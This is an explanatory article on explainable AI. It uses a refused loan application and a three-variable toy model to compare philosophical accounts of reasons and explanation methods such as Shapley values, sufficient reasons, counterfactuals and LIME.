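# Explainable AI: finding the reasons behind AI behaviour and making them intelligible to an audience

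## What explainable AI sets out to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the reasons behind an AI system's behaviour accessible to a given audience. The audience may be a person whose case the system has scored, an engineer who has to repair it, a regulator or, in a smaller part of the literature, another AI system. Researchers build methods that produce explanations, and they also debate what an explanation is and how to tell a good one from a bad one.

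Explaining an AI decision involves two tasks, as a refused loan shows. When a computer model scores a woman's loan application below the bank's cut-off, the bank turns her down, and she asks why. In a similar case used by Amgoud (2022), who works on the formal theory of explanations, the answer is that the applicant earns less than 40,000 and already has debts. To give that answer, somebody has to find out that salary and debt, out of everything on the form, accounted for the low score. Somebody also has to put this in words that the applicant can follow and perhaps act on. The two tasks are easy to confuse because a good answer combines their results in one sentence.

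### What a trained model is, and why it is a black box

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer has tuned to fit past examples. The bank starts with records of old loans, each marked as repaid or not. Training software repeatedly compares the function's outputs with the actual outcomes and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody writes down a rule for granting loans. The bank ends up with a function that turns a new application into a score.

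Sometimes the function is small enough to read. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it looks like this:

score = 2 × salary − 3 × debt − 5

Salary is in tens of thousands, debt is 1 if the applicant already owes money and 0 otherwise, and the bank refuses every negative score. An applicant with a debt and a salary of 36,000 gets 7.2 − 3 − 5 = −0.8, so the bank refuses her. Without the debt, she would score 2.2 and get the loan. With the debt, she would need a salary of at least 40,000. Anyone can check this by hand, and Amgoud's explanation follows directly from the formula.

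Many of the most successful models are much larger than this. Deep neural networks pass an input through many successive layers of simple calculations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of roughly 400 contributions to the field, describes these networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and calls them black boxes. People can observe the inputs and outputs of a black box, but its users cannot follow how it works.

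The term is ambiguous. The March 2025 draft of *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2025), the two international standards bodies' technical specification on explainability (TS 6254), distinguishes a "closed box", from which a program can obtain only the outputs, from an "opaque box", which does not hold its criteria in an intelligible form. The applicant faces a closed box because she sees only a letter. The bank's engineer can open every file and print every parameter, but the box is still opaque to him. The draft notes that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, so disclosing the parameters would not usually make the box intelligible. A box can also be closed without being opaque. If the bank kept the little formula above secret, it would be closed to the applicant, but anyone given the formula could read it.

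Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the concern with explaining AI to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs reasoned with rules written by people and could show the user which rules they had applied. A famous example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems after the mid-1980s, and the success of machine learning revived it. According to Chaput, Cordier and Mille, in *Explanation for Humans, for Machines, for Human-Machine Interactions?*, the American defence research agency DARPA launched the XAI concept in 2016 with deep learning in mind, and researchers in planning, robotics and other areas then took it up. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched a publication database in December 2019 and found that interest had spread through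 the research community only from 2017. Longo et al. (2024) describe explainable AI as a former niche that grew significantly within a few years.

### Interpretability and explainability

Researchers want models to have "interpretability" and "explainability", but they disagree on how the two differ. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe interpretability as passive, meaning the degree to which a model, as it stands, makes sense to a human observer. They describe explainability as active, covering any procedure meant to clarify how the model functions. By these definitions, the loan formula is interpretable, whereas a large neural network is at best explainable, through methods applied after training (called post hoc methods). This distinction is hard to maintain, though. In the same survey, they complain that people use the two words interchangeably, but a few lines later their glossary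 defines interpretability as the ability to explain, or to provide meaning in terms a human understands, which is very close to their definition of explainability.

Others divide the field differently. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) makes interpretability the general topic and distinguishes glass-box algorithms from explainable ones within it, which is roughly the distinction between passive and active under new names. *Modeling Implicit Learning* (Chraibi Kaadoud, 2022) presents interpretability as the capacity to break down all the inner mechanisms of a black box "without necessarily understanding them". By this definition, a black box could be interpretable even if nobody understood its mechanisms, which would be a contradiction under the definition used by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

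ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" and use explainability as the umbrella term, mainly so that a company facing a legal requirement can find the guidance it needs whichever word the law uses. In most papers, "interpretable" describes a model that people can read as it stands, and "explainable" describes one for which somebody can supply a readable account, but it's worth checking how each paper uses the terms.

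### Definitions that include an audience

The most useful part of the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is probably its definition of explainable AI. They start with the DARPA programme's stated aim, that users should understand and appropriately trust their AI systems, and find that it omits other purposes such as fairness. They then turn to a dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. Which details or reasons a model should give, and whether they make it clear, both depend on the audience. They therefore define an AI as explainable to a given audience if it gives details or reasons that make how it works clear or easy for that audience to understand.

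Even a simple model is therefore explainable only to a particular audience. The survey grades transparent models by how much of them a person can take in. To earn the strictest grade, a model must be simple enough for someone to work through as a whole in their head, so a long enough list of rules fails even when each rule is trivial. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a score much like the one above into a probability, can pass at every grade, but according to the survey it may still need charts and other aids when the audience is not expert. A loan officer may see at a glance what "− 3 × debt" means, but many applicants won't.

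ISO/IEC also includes the audience in its definition of explainability, which is the property of a system that lets "a given human audience" grasp the reasons for its behaviour. The word "human" makes this narrower than some researchers would like; Chaput and colleagues, for example, count machines among the possible recipients. The ISO/IEC draft uses "behaviour" broadly, to cover both a single decision and a statistical property of all the decisions a system makes. "Why did the system refuse me?" and "Why does it refuse so many people from my district?" are therefore both questions about behaviour, though an answer to one may not answer the other.

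ISO/IEC name evaluating trustworthiness as the overarching goal of explainable AI, and then give each party its own goal. Developers want to find and fix bugs, users want to judge how far to rely on a system, service providers want to show that they comply with the law, and policy makers want to know what explanation methods can and cannot do before they write rules around them. The list also includes auditors, evaluators, data providers, regulators and "AI subjects", such as the loan applicant. The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people affected by automatic decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which many read as a right to an explanation, as Confalonieri and colleagues note. Researchers emphasise different goals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed by declared goal, and more than a hundred fall under informativeness,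 which means giving people information about the problem and about the relations inside the model. Fourteen fall under fairness, which they assign to affected users and regulators, nine under trustworthiness, although several authors call it the primary aim of the field, and one under privacy.

### Two tasks

Both definitions mention reasons and somebody's understanding, and each of these gives the field a task. The first is the discovery of reasons, which means establishing what in the input, the model or its training accounts for the behaviour. The second is the representation of reasons, which means putting the findings into a form that the audience can understand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come close to stating both tasks when they adopt, from an earlier survey, the idea of an explanation as an interface that is both "an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to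 humans". Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the other.

*Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) makes the same split, describing the central problem of XAI as interpreting a model's predictions and presenting them in human-understandable form. KDnuggets' *Explaining the Explainable AI* (2020) is the most explicit, conjecturing that one stage uncovers what is truly happening in the model and the next conveys it to the user. Neither problem is new. In *Explainable AI*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and Lenca (2021) advise the field to borrow more from research on knowledge representation and on knowledge discovery, the search for valid, novel, useful and understandable patterns in data.

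According to KDnuggets, the first stage is relatively easy to formalise because it mostly involves measuring how well a simple stand-in imitates the black box. The bank would ordinarily test whether its model predicts who repays, but to test an explanation of the model, it would check whether the stand-in predicts whom the model scores below the cut-off. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the model is badly wrong about borrowers, and it may be most valuable then.

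Discovery is harder than this suggests. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, and the engineers imitate it with a rule about salary. If well-paid people mostly live in the same few districts, the rule will match the model's output on nearly every application. The engineers will then wrongly conclude that the model bases its decisions on salary, when they have only found a way to predict its outputs.

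Representation is harder to quantify. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* describes it as bridging a communication gap between the system and its users, with output tailored to each group. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that one can count the parameters removed when a model is simplified, but that no comparable count exists for a picture or a paragraph of text, and that it is hard to judge objectively whether a person has understood something.

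### How each task can fail alone

If the bank sent the applicant all the parameters of its neural network and every calculation it performed on her application, the information would be accurate, but she still couldn't tell whether paying off her debt would help. The French technical encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur makes the same point about real deep learning systems, whose solutions remain hard to understand even when all the parameters are accessible. Engineers could analyse this raw material and correctly find that her score fell because one internal quantity, a weighted mixture of eleven fields on the form, was unusually high. That compact finding may well be what a colleague repairing the model needs, but it would help the applicant no more than the full set of calculations did.

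Now suppose the bank writes to her instead: "Your salary is too low." She understands this at once, takes on extra work, and applies again with 41,000 a year. The bank refuses her again, because the score had depended on her postcode all along. She acted on the letter because it was clear, and nothing in it could have warned her that it was wrong. False explanations are not always honest mistakes. An explanation can persuade people without being true, and Confalonieri and colleagues note that companies may want persuasive explanations in recommender systems, the software that suggests products to customers, because these raise the chance of a purchase.

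People often propose trading accuracy for intelligibility, or the reverse. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that lay users may prefer a less accurate account that they can follow, and experts a more technical one. But lay users may not want to give up much accuracy. The same review cites a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that oversimplified explanations damaged users' trust. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* raises a difficulty for anyone hoping to avoid the trade. If researchers could build a readable, rule-based account that matched the model accurately enough, the bank could discard the model and use the rules. This is an objection to readable accounts of a whole model. It has much less force against an account of one refusal, which only has to hold for this applicant and perhaps for people very like her.

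The bank might still defend its salary letter by citing the ISO/IEC draft, which defines an explanation as the result of expressing either a "rationale" or a "justification" in a way that humans can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing the decision, whatever the actual causes were. If a salary of 36,000 would have been sufficient grounds for refusing the loan, the letter might pass as a justification even though the model based its decision on the postcode. Whether the applicant has then learned the reason for her refusal depends on whether a reason has to be a cause.

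## What counts as a reason for a machine's output

"Why did it turn me down?" can mean at least four things, and the refused applicant would get a different answer to each.

A rejected loan applicant who asks for the reason may be asking what caused the output. Her postcode caused it, since she would have scored above the cut-off with the same salary and debt but a different postcode. Someone could trace the cause further back, to old loan records in which borrowers from her district had repaid less often, and to the training that encoded this pattern in the model's parameters.

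She may be asking what consideration the system acted on. A loan officer who refused her would have had a consideration in mind, perhaps that people from her district tend to fall behind on repayments and that he wanted to spare the bank a loss. Philosophers dispute whether a model ever acts on a consideration in this sense.

She may want to know what would justify the refusal. The bank could argue that anyone who earns 36,000 and already owes money will probably struggle with the repayments. That may be a good argument for refusing her, even though her salary had no effect on the score.

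Or she may be asking why people built the system that way. The bank wanted fewer bad loans, and its engineers kept the postcode among the inputs because the model predicted repayment better with it. These are clearly reasons, since people had them. But the bank could give the same answer to an applicant it accepted, so the answer doesn't tell her what was different about her case.

(Each question also has a contrastive form, "why me and not my neighbour?", which affects how best to word the answer.)

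### Motives and justifications

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are considerations that somebody acted on, from normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, nearly everyone who now writes on the topic accepts this distinction. A motivating reason must seem to the agent to count in favour of the action, and it serves as a premise in whatever reasoning leads to it.

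Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference between explaining an action and justifying it with a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood so that the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

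They use the distinction against a popular family of XAI methods, which fit a simple stand-in model around a single decision and report which inputs mattered in the stand-in. Suppose an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney and he demands to know why. He expects to hear what moved the system, and on their view these methods cannot tell him. Nor do the methods give him a moral reason, because fitting a stand-in is a technical procedure that doesn't reliably track moral considerations. (Their introduction is more generous, allowing that such methods deliver normative reasons "at most". The later, stricter claim seems right: a list of influential inputs may include the postcode without giving any hint of whether the postcode ought to count.)

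They argue that the patient is owed a justification. Somebody should be able to defend the patient's place in the queue by citing his need, the likely success of the transplant and the years it would give him, within limits such as a ban on considering race. The defence might rest on the process, the pattern of outcomes or both, and they expect the right choice to vary with the setting. Their model is the American appeals judge, who reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to find out what really moved her. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* similarly argues that, in law generally, an institution's justifying reasons matter and the personal motives of its staff do not.

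This kind of justification demands more than the one in the ISO/IEC draft, which only has to be sufficient for choosing the decision. It also differs from an account of why people built the system, although the two are easily confused. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) observes that people affected by a decision ask why it is right as well as how it came about, and says justifications should link a system's behaviour to its goals, principles or purposes. But a purpose justifies a decision only if the purpose is good and the decision serves it by acceptable means. The bank's wish to lose less money, for example, doesn't by itself show that it may count the applicant's neighbours against her.

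Babic and colleagues are right that explaining a decision doesn't justify it. They imagine a simple, public rule for allocating organs that uses only accepted factors, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less. The example also shows that justification can't replace the search for causes, because nobody could object to the car clause without knowing it was there. Their own ban on race also requires somebody to check whether race, or something that closely tracks it, affected the ranking. They concede in a note that even their appeals judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A bank that only had to justify its refusals could defend one that depended on the applicant's postcode by citing only salary and debt.

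### Whether XAI can give the model's own reasons

People who work on XAI often talk as though their methods reveal what the model was thinking. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) names two 2022 works that explicitly defend this way of talking, one by Zerilli and one by Baum and colleagues.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli says that people want an explanation to be complete, faithful to how the system computes its output, and understandable to the person affected. Researchers often make explanations of deep networks understandable by making them less complete and less faithful. Zerilli thinks this approach is broadly right, though critics consider it a failing of the field. He considers humans, like deep networks, too complex for anyone to follow step by step, yet people still explain human decisions. For example, they say that a judge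 gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him.

To explain why this works, Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics to its parts (the physical stance), rely on what its parts are for (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is by far the easiest way to predict a chess computer. One assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, then looks for the move a sensible player would make. Zerilli concludes that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified if the explanation is structured roughly in terms of beliefs and desires and also lets them track the system's behaviour.

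For the loan, such an explanation might be that the system aims to avoid defaults and takes people from this district to be likely to default, which the applicant can dispute. The requirement that an explanation track behaviour also rules out the bank's salary letter, which led her to expect a loan at 41,000. The requirement protects less well against the engineers' salary rule, because that rule tracks almost every decision as long as salary and postcode are correlated.

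*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* questions the argument that human decisions are just as opaque as a machine's, so simplified reasons should be enough for both. A loan officer who tells an applicant that her debt decided the outcome is under some pressure to treat the next indebted applicant the same way. A stand-in model fitted afterwards has no such effect on the network it describes.

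Graff's objection goes deeper, because he denies that the model has reasons to report. He assumes for the sake of argument that XAI methods do explain something, and asks what type of explanation they give. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain a decision by reasons is to give the motivating reasons of whoever made it.
2. Philosophical accounts of such explanations fall into two main families, which he calls causal or dispositional and interpretative.
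3. On the causal or dispositional accounts, motivating reasons involve normative attitudes, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground any.
4. On the interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer further normative why-questions accurately, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs.
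5. Black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, don't meet these conditions.

He concludes that XAI outputs are better understood as explanations of another type, such as causal ones.

A normative attitude is, roughly, taking something to count for or against an action. A river is disposed to flood a low-lying field, and the field's lowness helps to cause the flood, but the river doesn't take the lowness to count in favour of flooding. The loan model is likewise disposed to give low scores to people from one district, and under step 3 Graff's opponents must say what more there is to it than that. For step 4, suppose the applicant asks why where she lives should count against her. The loan officer can reply that many borrowers there have fallen behind and that the bank has to protect its depositors. A report that the postcode lowered her score by 1.9 points would not answer her question.

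The division into two families might leave something out. Singh's *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* rejects three dominant views of motivating reasons, so Graff has no settled list to work through. But Singh's own account ties motivating reasons closely to normative ones, as the title indicates, and a loan model would probably satisfy it no more easily.

A better reply, from a follower of Dennett, is that step 4 asks for too much. On this view, the chess computer has a recognisable concern in the only sense that matters if treating it as wanting to win predicts its moves. This is fairly persuasive for chess but much less so for credit scoring. A predatory lender could use the bank's loan model, with every parameter unchanged, to find people likely to default and profit from the penalties. The scores would be identical, but the "desire" to avoid defaults would be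 gone, because it was the bank's and not the model's.

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues offer a different defence of explaining AI outputs by the systems' own practical reasons and reasoning. They argue that such explanations can be fitting, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. The premise is plausible, but a pocket calculator also works very well for its users, and hardly anyone thinks that it acts for reasons. Their argument therefore needs a further step to distinguish AI systems from calculators.

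Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) make a more technical attempt in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, applying a formal theory of reasons to the inside of a network. They compute a "reason vector" for each neuron (one of the network's small calculating units) and report that intervening on a neuron according to its vector changes the output as expected. This is useful evidence about causes inside the network, but Graff could accept all of it, because a predictable change in the output doesn't show that the network takes anything to count in favour of anything. Hornischer and Leitgeb present their work as a first step in a larger programme, proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers in 2025, to describe an AI system by the propositions that capture its goals and its picture of the world. If this programme succeeded, it would supply the concerns and beliefs that step 4 requires, but the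 paper quotes Chalmers as saying that there are not yet any "broad and reliable techniques" for it.

Graff also worries that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead users to rely on a system too much. If the bank says the system "considered her circumstances", the applicant may assume it would have taken her plan to move next month into account. This is a prediction about what users will believe, so only studies of users can settle it.

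### Language models that give reasons in words

Graff's article is about models that classify, such as loan scorers. The idea that a model has reasons for its output seems much harder to dismiss for a large language model, which produces text. It will produce an answer when asked why a postcode should count against an applicant, and will also answer follow-up questions. Its output may also include a stated aim, and deliberations before a decision.

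On some philosophical views, having reasons is mostly a matter of being able to give and ask for them. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, follows the philosopher Robert Brandom and argues that an AI system can count as a rational agent, however complex its network, if it can take part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. A person who gives a reason takes on commitments and has to defend or withdraw them when someone points out a conflict, so producing sentences that sound like reasons is not enough to take part.

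Graff's step 4 still includes the word "accurately". Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the explanations these models give of their own output aren't really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced it. That judgement dates from May 2024, and it would take experiments to establish whether it holds for a given model today. Suppose a model writes "she already has debts, so repayment is unlikely" and then refuses the loan. If deleting or reversing that sentence reliably changed the decision, the sentence would be working much as a premise does in human reasoning. If the decision stayed the same whatever the sentence said, the sentence would not be a reason for it. Faithfulness tests try to establish which is the case.

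So for language models part of the dispute becomes empirical, which it never really was for the loan scorer. A good result would partly meet step 4. It would do less for step 3, since a sentence can steer an output without the model regarding anything as a point in that output's favour. In his later doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff takes a position that no such experiment could overturn. He argues that existing and prospective AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share the human "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared practices that give words like "reason" their sense. He also applies his argument about motivating reasons to AI systems generally. Anyone who rejects the point about forms of life will want to know which human practice is missing, and why talking with people all day doesn't count as sharing it.

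### Explanation or understanding

Perhaps XAI can do without motivating reasons and simply explain its models as scientists explain anything else. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that it can. They took four standard accounts of scientific explanation and held that each applies to deep neural networks as it would to any natural phenomenon. The oldest of these is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, on which one explains an event by deducing it from general laws together with particular facts, all of them true. The little loan formula from the previous section fits this pattern:

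Law: score = 2 × salary − 3 × debt − 5, and the bank refuses every negative score

Facts: salary = 3.6, debt = 1

Conclusion: score = −0.8, so the bank refuses

For a neural network, the weights and architecture serve as the law, the input values are the facts, and the output follows from them as before. The deduction may now have millions of premises. Erasmus and colleagues argue that a complex explanation is harder to manage but is still an explanation, though they explicitly do not claim that it is a good one.

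In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the thesis that every output has an explanation is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If it means a true account that somebody can give, he thinks the thesis is false because nobody can give one for deep networks.

Some of Páez's arguments for this are weak. He points out that many different parameter settings would predict about equally well, and infers that nobody can verify which of them produced a given output. That is a problem for someone inferring the parameters from data, but the bank's engineer can read them from the file. Even Zerilli, who has little interest in complete explanations, accepts that every such model is formally a "mathematical glass box". Páez also objects that a trained model is too particular to count as a law, because it is a list of facts about one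 custom-made artefact. But earlier in the same chapter he likens models to laws of nature, because each covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

His argument about nonlinearity is stronger. In the loan formula, a debt lowers every applicant's score by three points. In a deep network, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, so a complete list of weights doesn't show what the debt contributed. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* raises the related concern that philosophers of science developed their accounts of explanation mainly for concrete phenomena, whereas a trained model is a mathematical object. Deducing its output from its parameters only repeats the calculation, so the deduction Erasmus and colleagues describe can be valid without helping the applicant.

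Páez proposes making understanding the goal instead, for three reasons he set out in an earlier article, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. First, scientific explanations have to be true, which he thinks is usually impossible for a black box, whereas many accounts of understanding allow some falsehood. Second, understanding depends on who is trying to understand, and a doctor or parole officer who uses a model isn't expected to become a computer scientist. Third, trust depends on people's interests and their willingness to take risks, so an explanation alone won't produce it.

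This tolerance for falsehood is ordinary in science. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* points out that idealised models misrepresent the things they describe and still give people genuine understanding of them. A simple approximation of a network might do the same. The danger is that "understanding" comes to mean a feeling, and the applicant felt that she understood the salary letter. Páez avoids this in the later chapter by tying understanding to success in using the system. By that standard she had understood nothing, since she acted on the letter and failed. The standard is less helpful when the audience uses the system for only a narrow purpose. A clerk who only needs to guess which applications will fail could succeed with the false salary rule for years.

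### What each view asks of discovery

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, anyone with access to the model can complete the task of discovery by listing the parameters and the input. The only difficulty left is representation, where somebody has to choose which of several million true statements to tell the applicant.

Zerilli would have researchers look for a description of the system in terms of aims and beliefs, and check it against the system's decisions on new applications. They wouldn't need to examine the network's internals, but the salary rule shows that they would have to pick test cases that break the usual link between salary and postcode. For Páez, discovery and representation are hard to separate, because how inaccurate an approximation may be depends on what its audience wants to do with it. Babic and colleagues would start by examining whom the bank refuses and whether it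 can defend the pattern, but if their moral standards forbid the use of some factor, they also need to know what caused the decisions.

Graff sees discovery as a search for causes and thinks researchers should report what they find as causes. They can begin as they would with any other machine, by changing the postcode on the form and seeing whether the score changes.

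## Discovering reasons from inputs and outputs

You can change an answer on the form and watch the score without seeing the model's parameters. Several families of XAI methods build on this idea, treating the model as a function to query. They differ in which inputs they change and how they summarise the results. When two methods disagree about a large model, it is hard to tell whether one is wrong or they measure different things. Using a model small enough to check by hand removes this difficulty.

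Suppose a lender's model uses three facts about each applicant: whether she has a steady income (I), no past default (N), and a guarantor (G), someone who will repay the loan if she can't. Each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. The model approves an applicant (output 1) if she has a steady income and either no past default or a guarantor. Otherwise it refuses her (output 0).

f(I, N, G) = I and (N or G)

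Our applicant has a steady income, a past default and no guarantor, so I = 1, N = 0, G = 0, and the model refuses her. Everyone can see the whole rule, so any dispute about why the model refused her must be about what "why" means.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the winnings when they join, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. XAI researchers treat the facts about a case as the members and the model's output as the winnings. The result is an attribution, a score for each fact. The best-known tool of this kind is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

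The method needs a number for what a group of facts "wins" without the others. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) sets out one version, in which this number, v(S), is the model's average output when the facts in the group S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the three facts are independent and that yes and no are equally likely for each (correlated facts, such as salary and postcode, make the averages harder to define). The model then approves three of the eight equally likely applicants, so its average output is 3/8 = 0.375.

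| Facts kept at the applicant's values | Approvals among the matching cases | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 8 | 3/8 |
| I = 1 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| N = 0 | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| G = 0 | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| I = 1, N = 0 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| I = 1, G = 0 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| N = 0, G = 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| all three | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value of a fact i, out of n facts in total, is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

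where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of facts in the group. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three facts, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for a group of one and 1/3 for a group of two.

For income, the groups are none, {N}, {G} and {N, G}:

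φ(I) = 1/3 × (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0)
= 3/24 + 1/24 + 1/24 + 0 = **+5/24**

For the default record, they are none, {I}, {G} and {I, G}:

φ(N) = 1/3 × (1/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 1/2)
= −1/24 − 1/24 − 1/24 − 4/24 = **−7/24**

For the guarantor, they are none, {I}, {N} and {I, N}:

φ(G) = 1/3 × (1/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 1/2)
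= −1/24 − 1/24 − 1/24 − 4/24 = **−7/24**

The three values sum to −9/24 = −0.375, which is the applicant's output of 0 minus the average output of 0.375. Her income raised the output, but her default and lack of a guarantor together lowered it by more.

These values depend on the other applicants as well as on the model. If nine in ten applicants had a steady income, with everything else unchanged, the calculation would give income only 1/24, even though the lender would still use the same rule and refuse the woman. Having a steady income would no longer distinguish her much from the average applicant.

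### Sufficient reasons and counterfactual explanations

Another approach is to look for facts that guarantee the refusal. *A Pinch of XAI from a KR Perspective* (Marquis, Audemard and colleagues, 2021) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of an applicant's characteristics for which the model gives everyone who shares them the same classification. Darwiche and Hirth, among others, studied such reasons in 2020, and Marques-Silva and Huang call them abductive explanations.

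With three facts, one can simply test every group:

- I = 1 alone guarantees nothing, because the model approves people with a steady income and a guarantor.
- N = 0 alone fails, because someone with a default is approved if she has a steady income and a guarantor.
- G = 0 alone fails, because someone without a guarantor is approved if she has a steady income and no default.
- I = 1 with N = 0 fails if there is a guarantor, and I = 1 with G = 0 fails if there is no default.
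- N = 0 with G = 0 succeeds. The model refuses such a person whatever her income.

All three facts together also guarantee the refusal, but the set isn't minimal because income can be dropped. The only sufficient reason is therefore that she has a past default and no guarantor. Finding it did not involve the probabilities of the different answers.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. If N changes to 1, the applicant has a steady income and no default, and the model approves her. Changing G to 1 also leads to approval, but changing I to 0 does not. The two smallest counterfactuals therefore change one fact each. They are "if you had never defaulted", which she can no longer do anything about, and "if you had a guarantor", which she still can.

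Marques-Silva and Huang describe how each sufficient reason is a minimal set containing at least one fact from every minimal counterfactual, and vice versa. Here the minimal counterfactuals are {N} and {G}, so the only sufficient reason is {N, G}. Holding both facts fixed guarantees the refusal because it rules out every change that could reverse it.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate, or stand-in, model of the kind that Babic and colleagues object to. It makes altered copies of the applicant's data and queries the original model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, making the copies that most resemble the applicant count more. The formula is typically a weighted sum, whose weights serve as the attributions.

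Changing how much more weight close copies get can reverse the result. If all eight possible applicants count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives a steady income a weight of 0.75, and a clean record and a guarantor 0.25 each. If each changed fact instead cuts a copy's weight to a quarter of what it was, income drops to 0.36 and the other two rise to 0.64 each. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, income approaches 0 and the others approach 1, which matches the counterfactuals. Each formula is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, so whether income is the most important fact or an unimportant one depends on a setting the applicant will never hear about.

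### Whether the applicant's income mattered

Her income has a Shapley value of +5/24 but appears in no sufficient reason. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), regard cases like this as evidence that Shapley values mislead. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. With the default and the missing guarantor fixed, she would be refused at any income, so they think a measure of importance should give income a value of zero.

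Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common the problem is by checking all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The percentage is high partly because one such input is enough for a function to count. The loan example belongs to this mildest category, since income has the smallest score of the three. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 61.72% of the functions, but in only about a tenth of the individual cases, each a function paired with one input. It ranks above all the other features in 1.90% of the functions, and in 1,664 of more than a million cases.

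Marques-Silva and Huang reject defences of Shapley values that rely on sign, such as the argument that nobody would mistake income for a cause of the refusal because its Shapley value is positive. In their worked example, the irrelevant feature has the opposite sign to the others, and they still object that it plays no role in producing or changing the prediction.

Shapley values and sufficient reasons can differ and both be correct, because they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the same of attribution methods that disagree with one another: if they compute different quantities, "it would be strange if they agreed." The Shapley calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant and divides up the change in the average output as her facts are added. Learning only that she has a steady income raises the average from 0.375 to 0.75, so income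 counted in her favour. A sufficient reason identifies facts that guaranteed the refusal, and income was not one of them.

The questions can also differ in whether the answer should start from the output. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks why a spam filter classified an email as spam. She might want an explanation that would have worked before the filter gave its result, or one that starts from the result. A counterfactual can only be the second kind, because one must know the output before looking for a change that would reverse it.

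Even within the Shapley approach, the answer depends on the comparison. Instead of the average applicant, the reference could be a woman whom the model approves and who has a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor. The two women have the same income, so income would then get exactly 0, and the default and the missing guarantor would get −1/2 each. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the objection that there are other definitions, and promises to document problems with versions that use such a reference point too.

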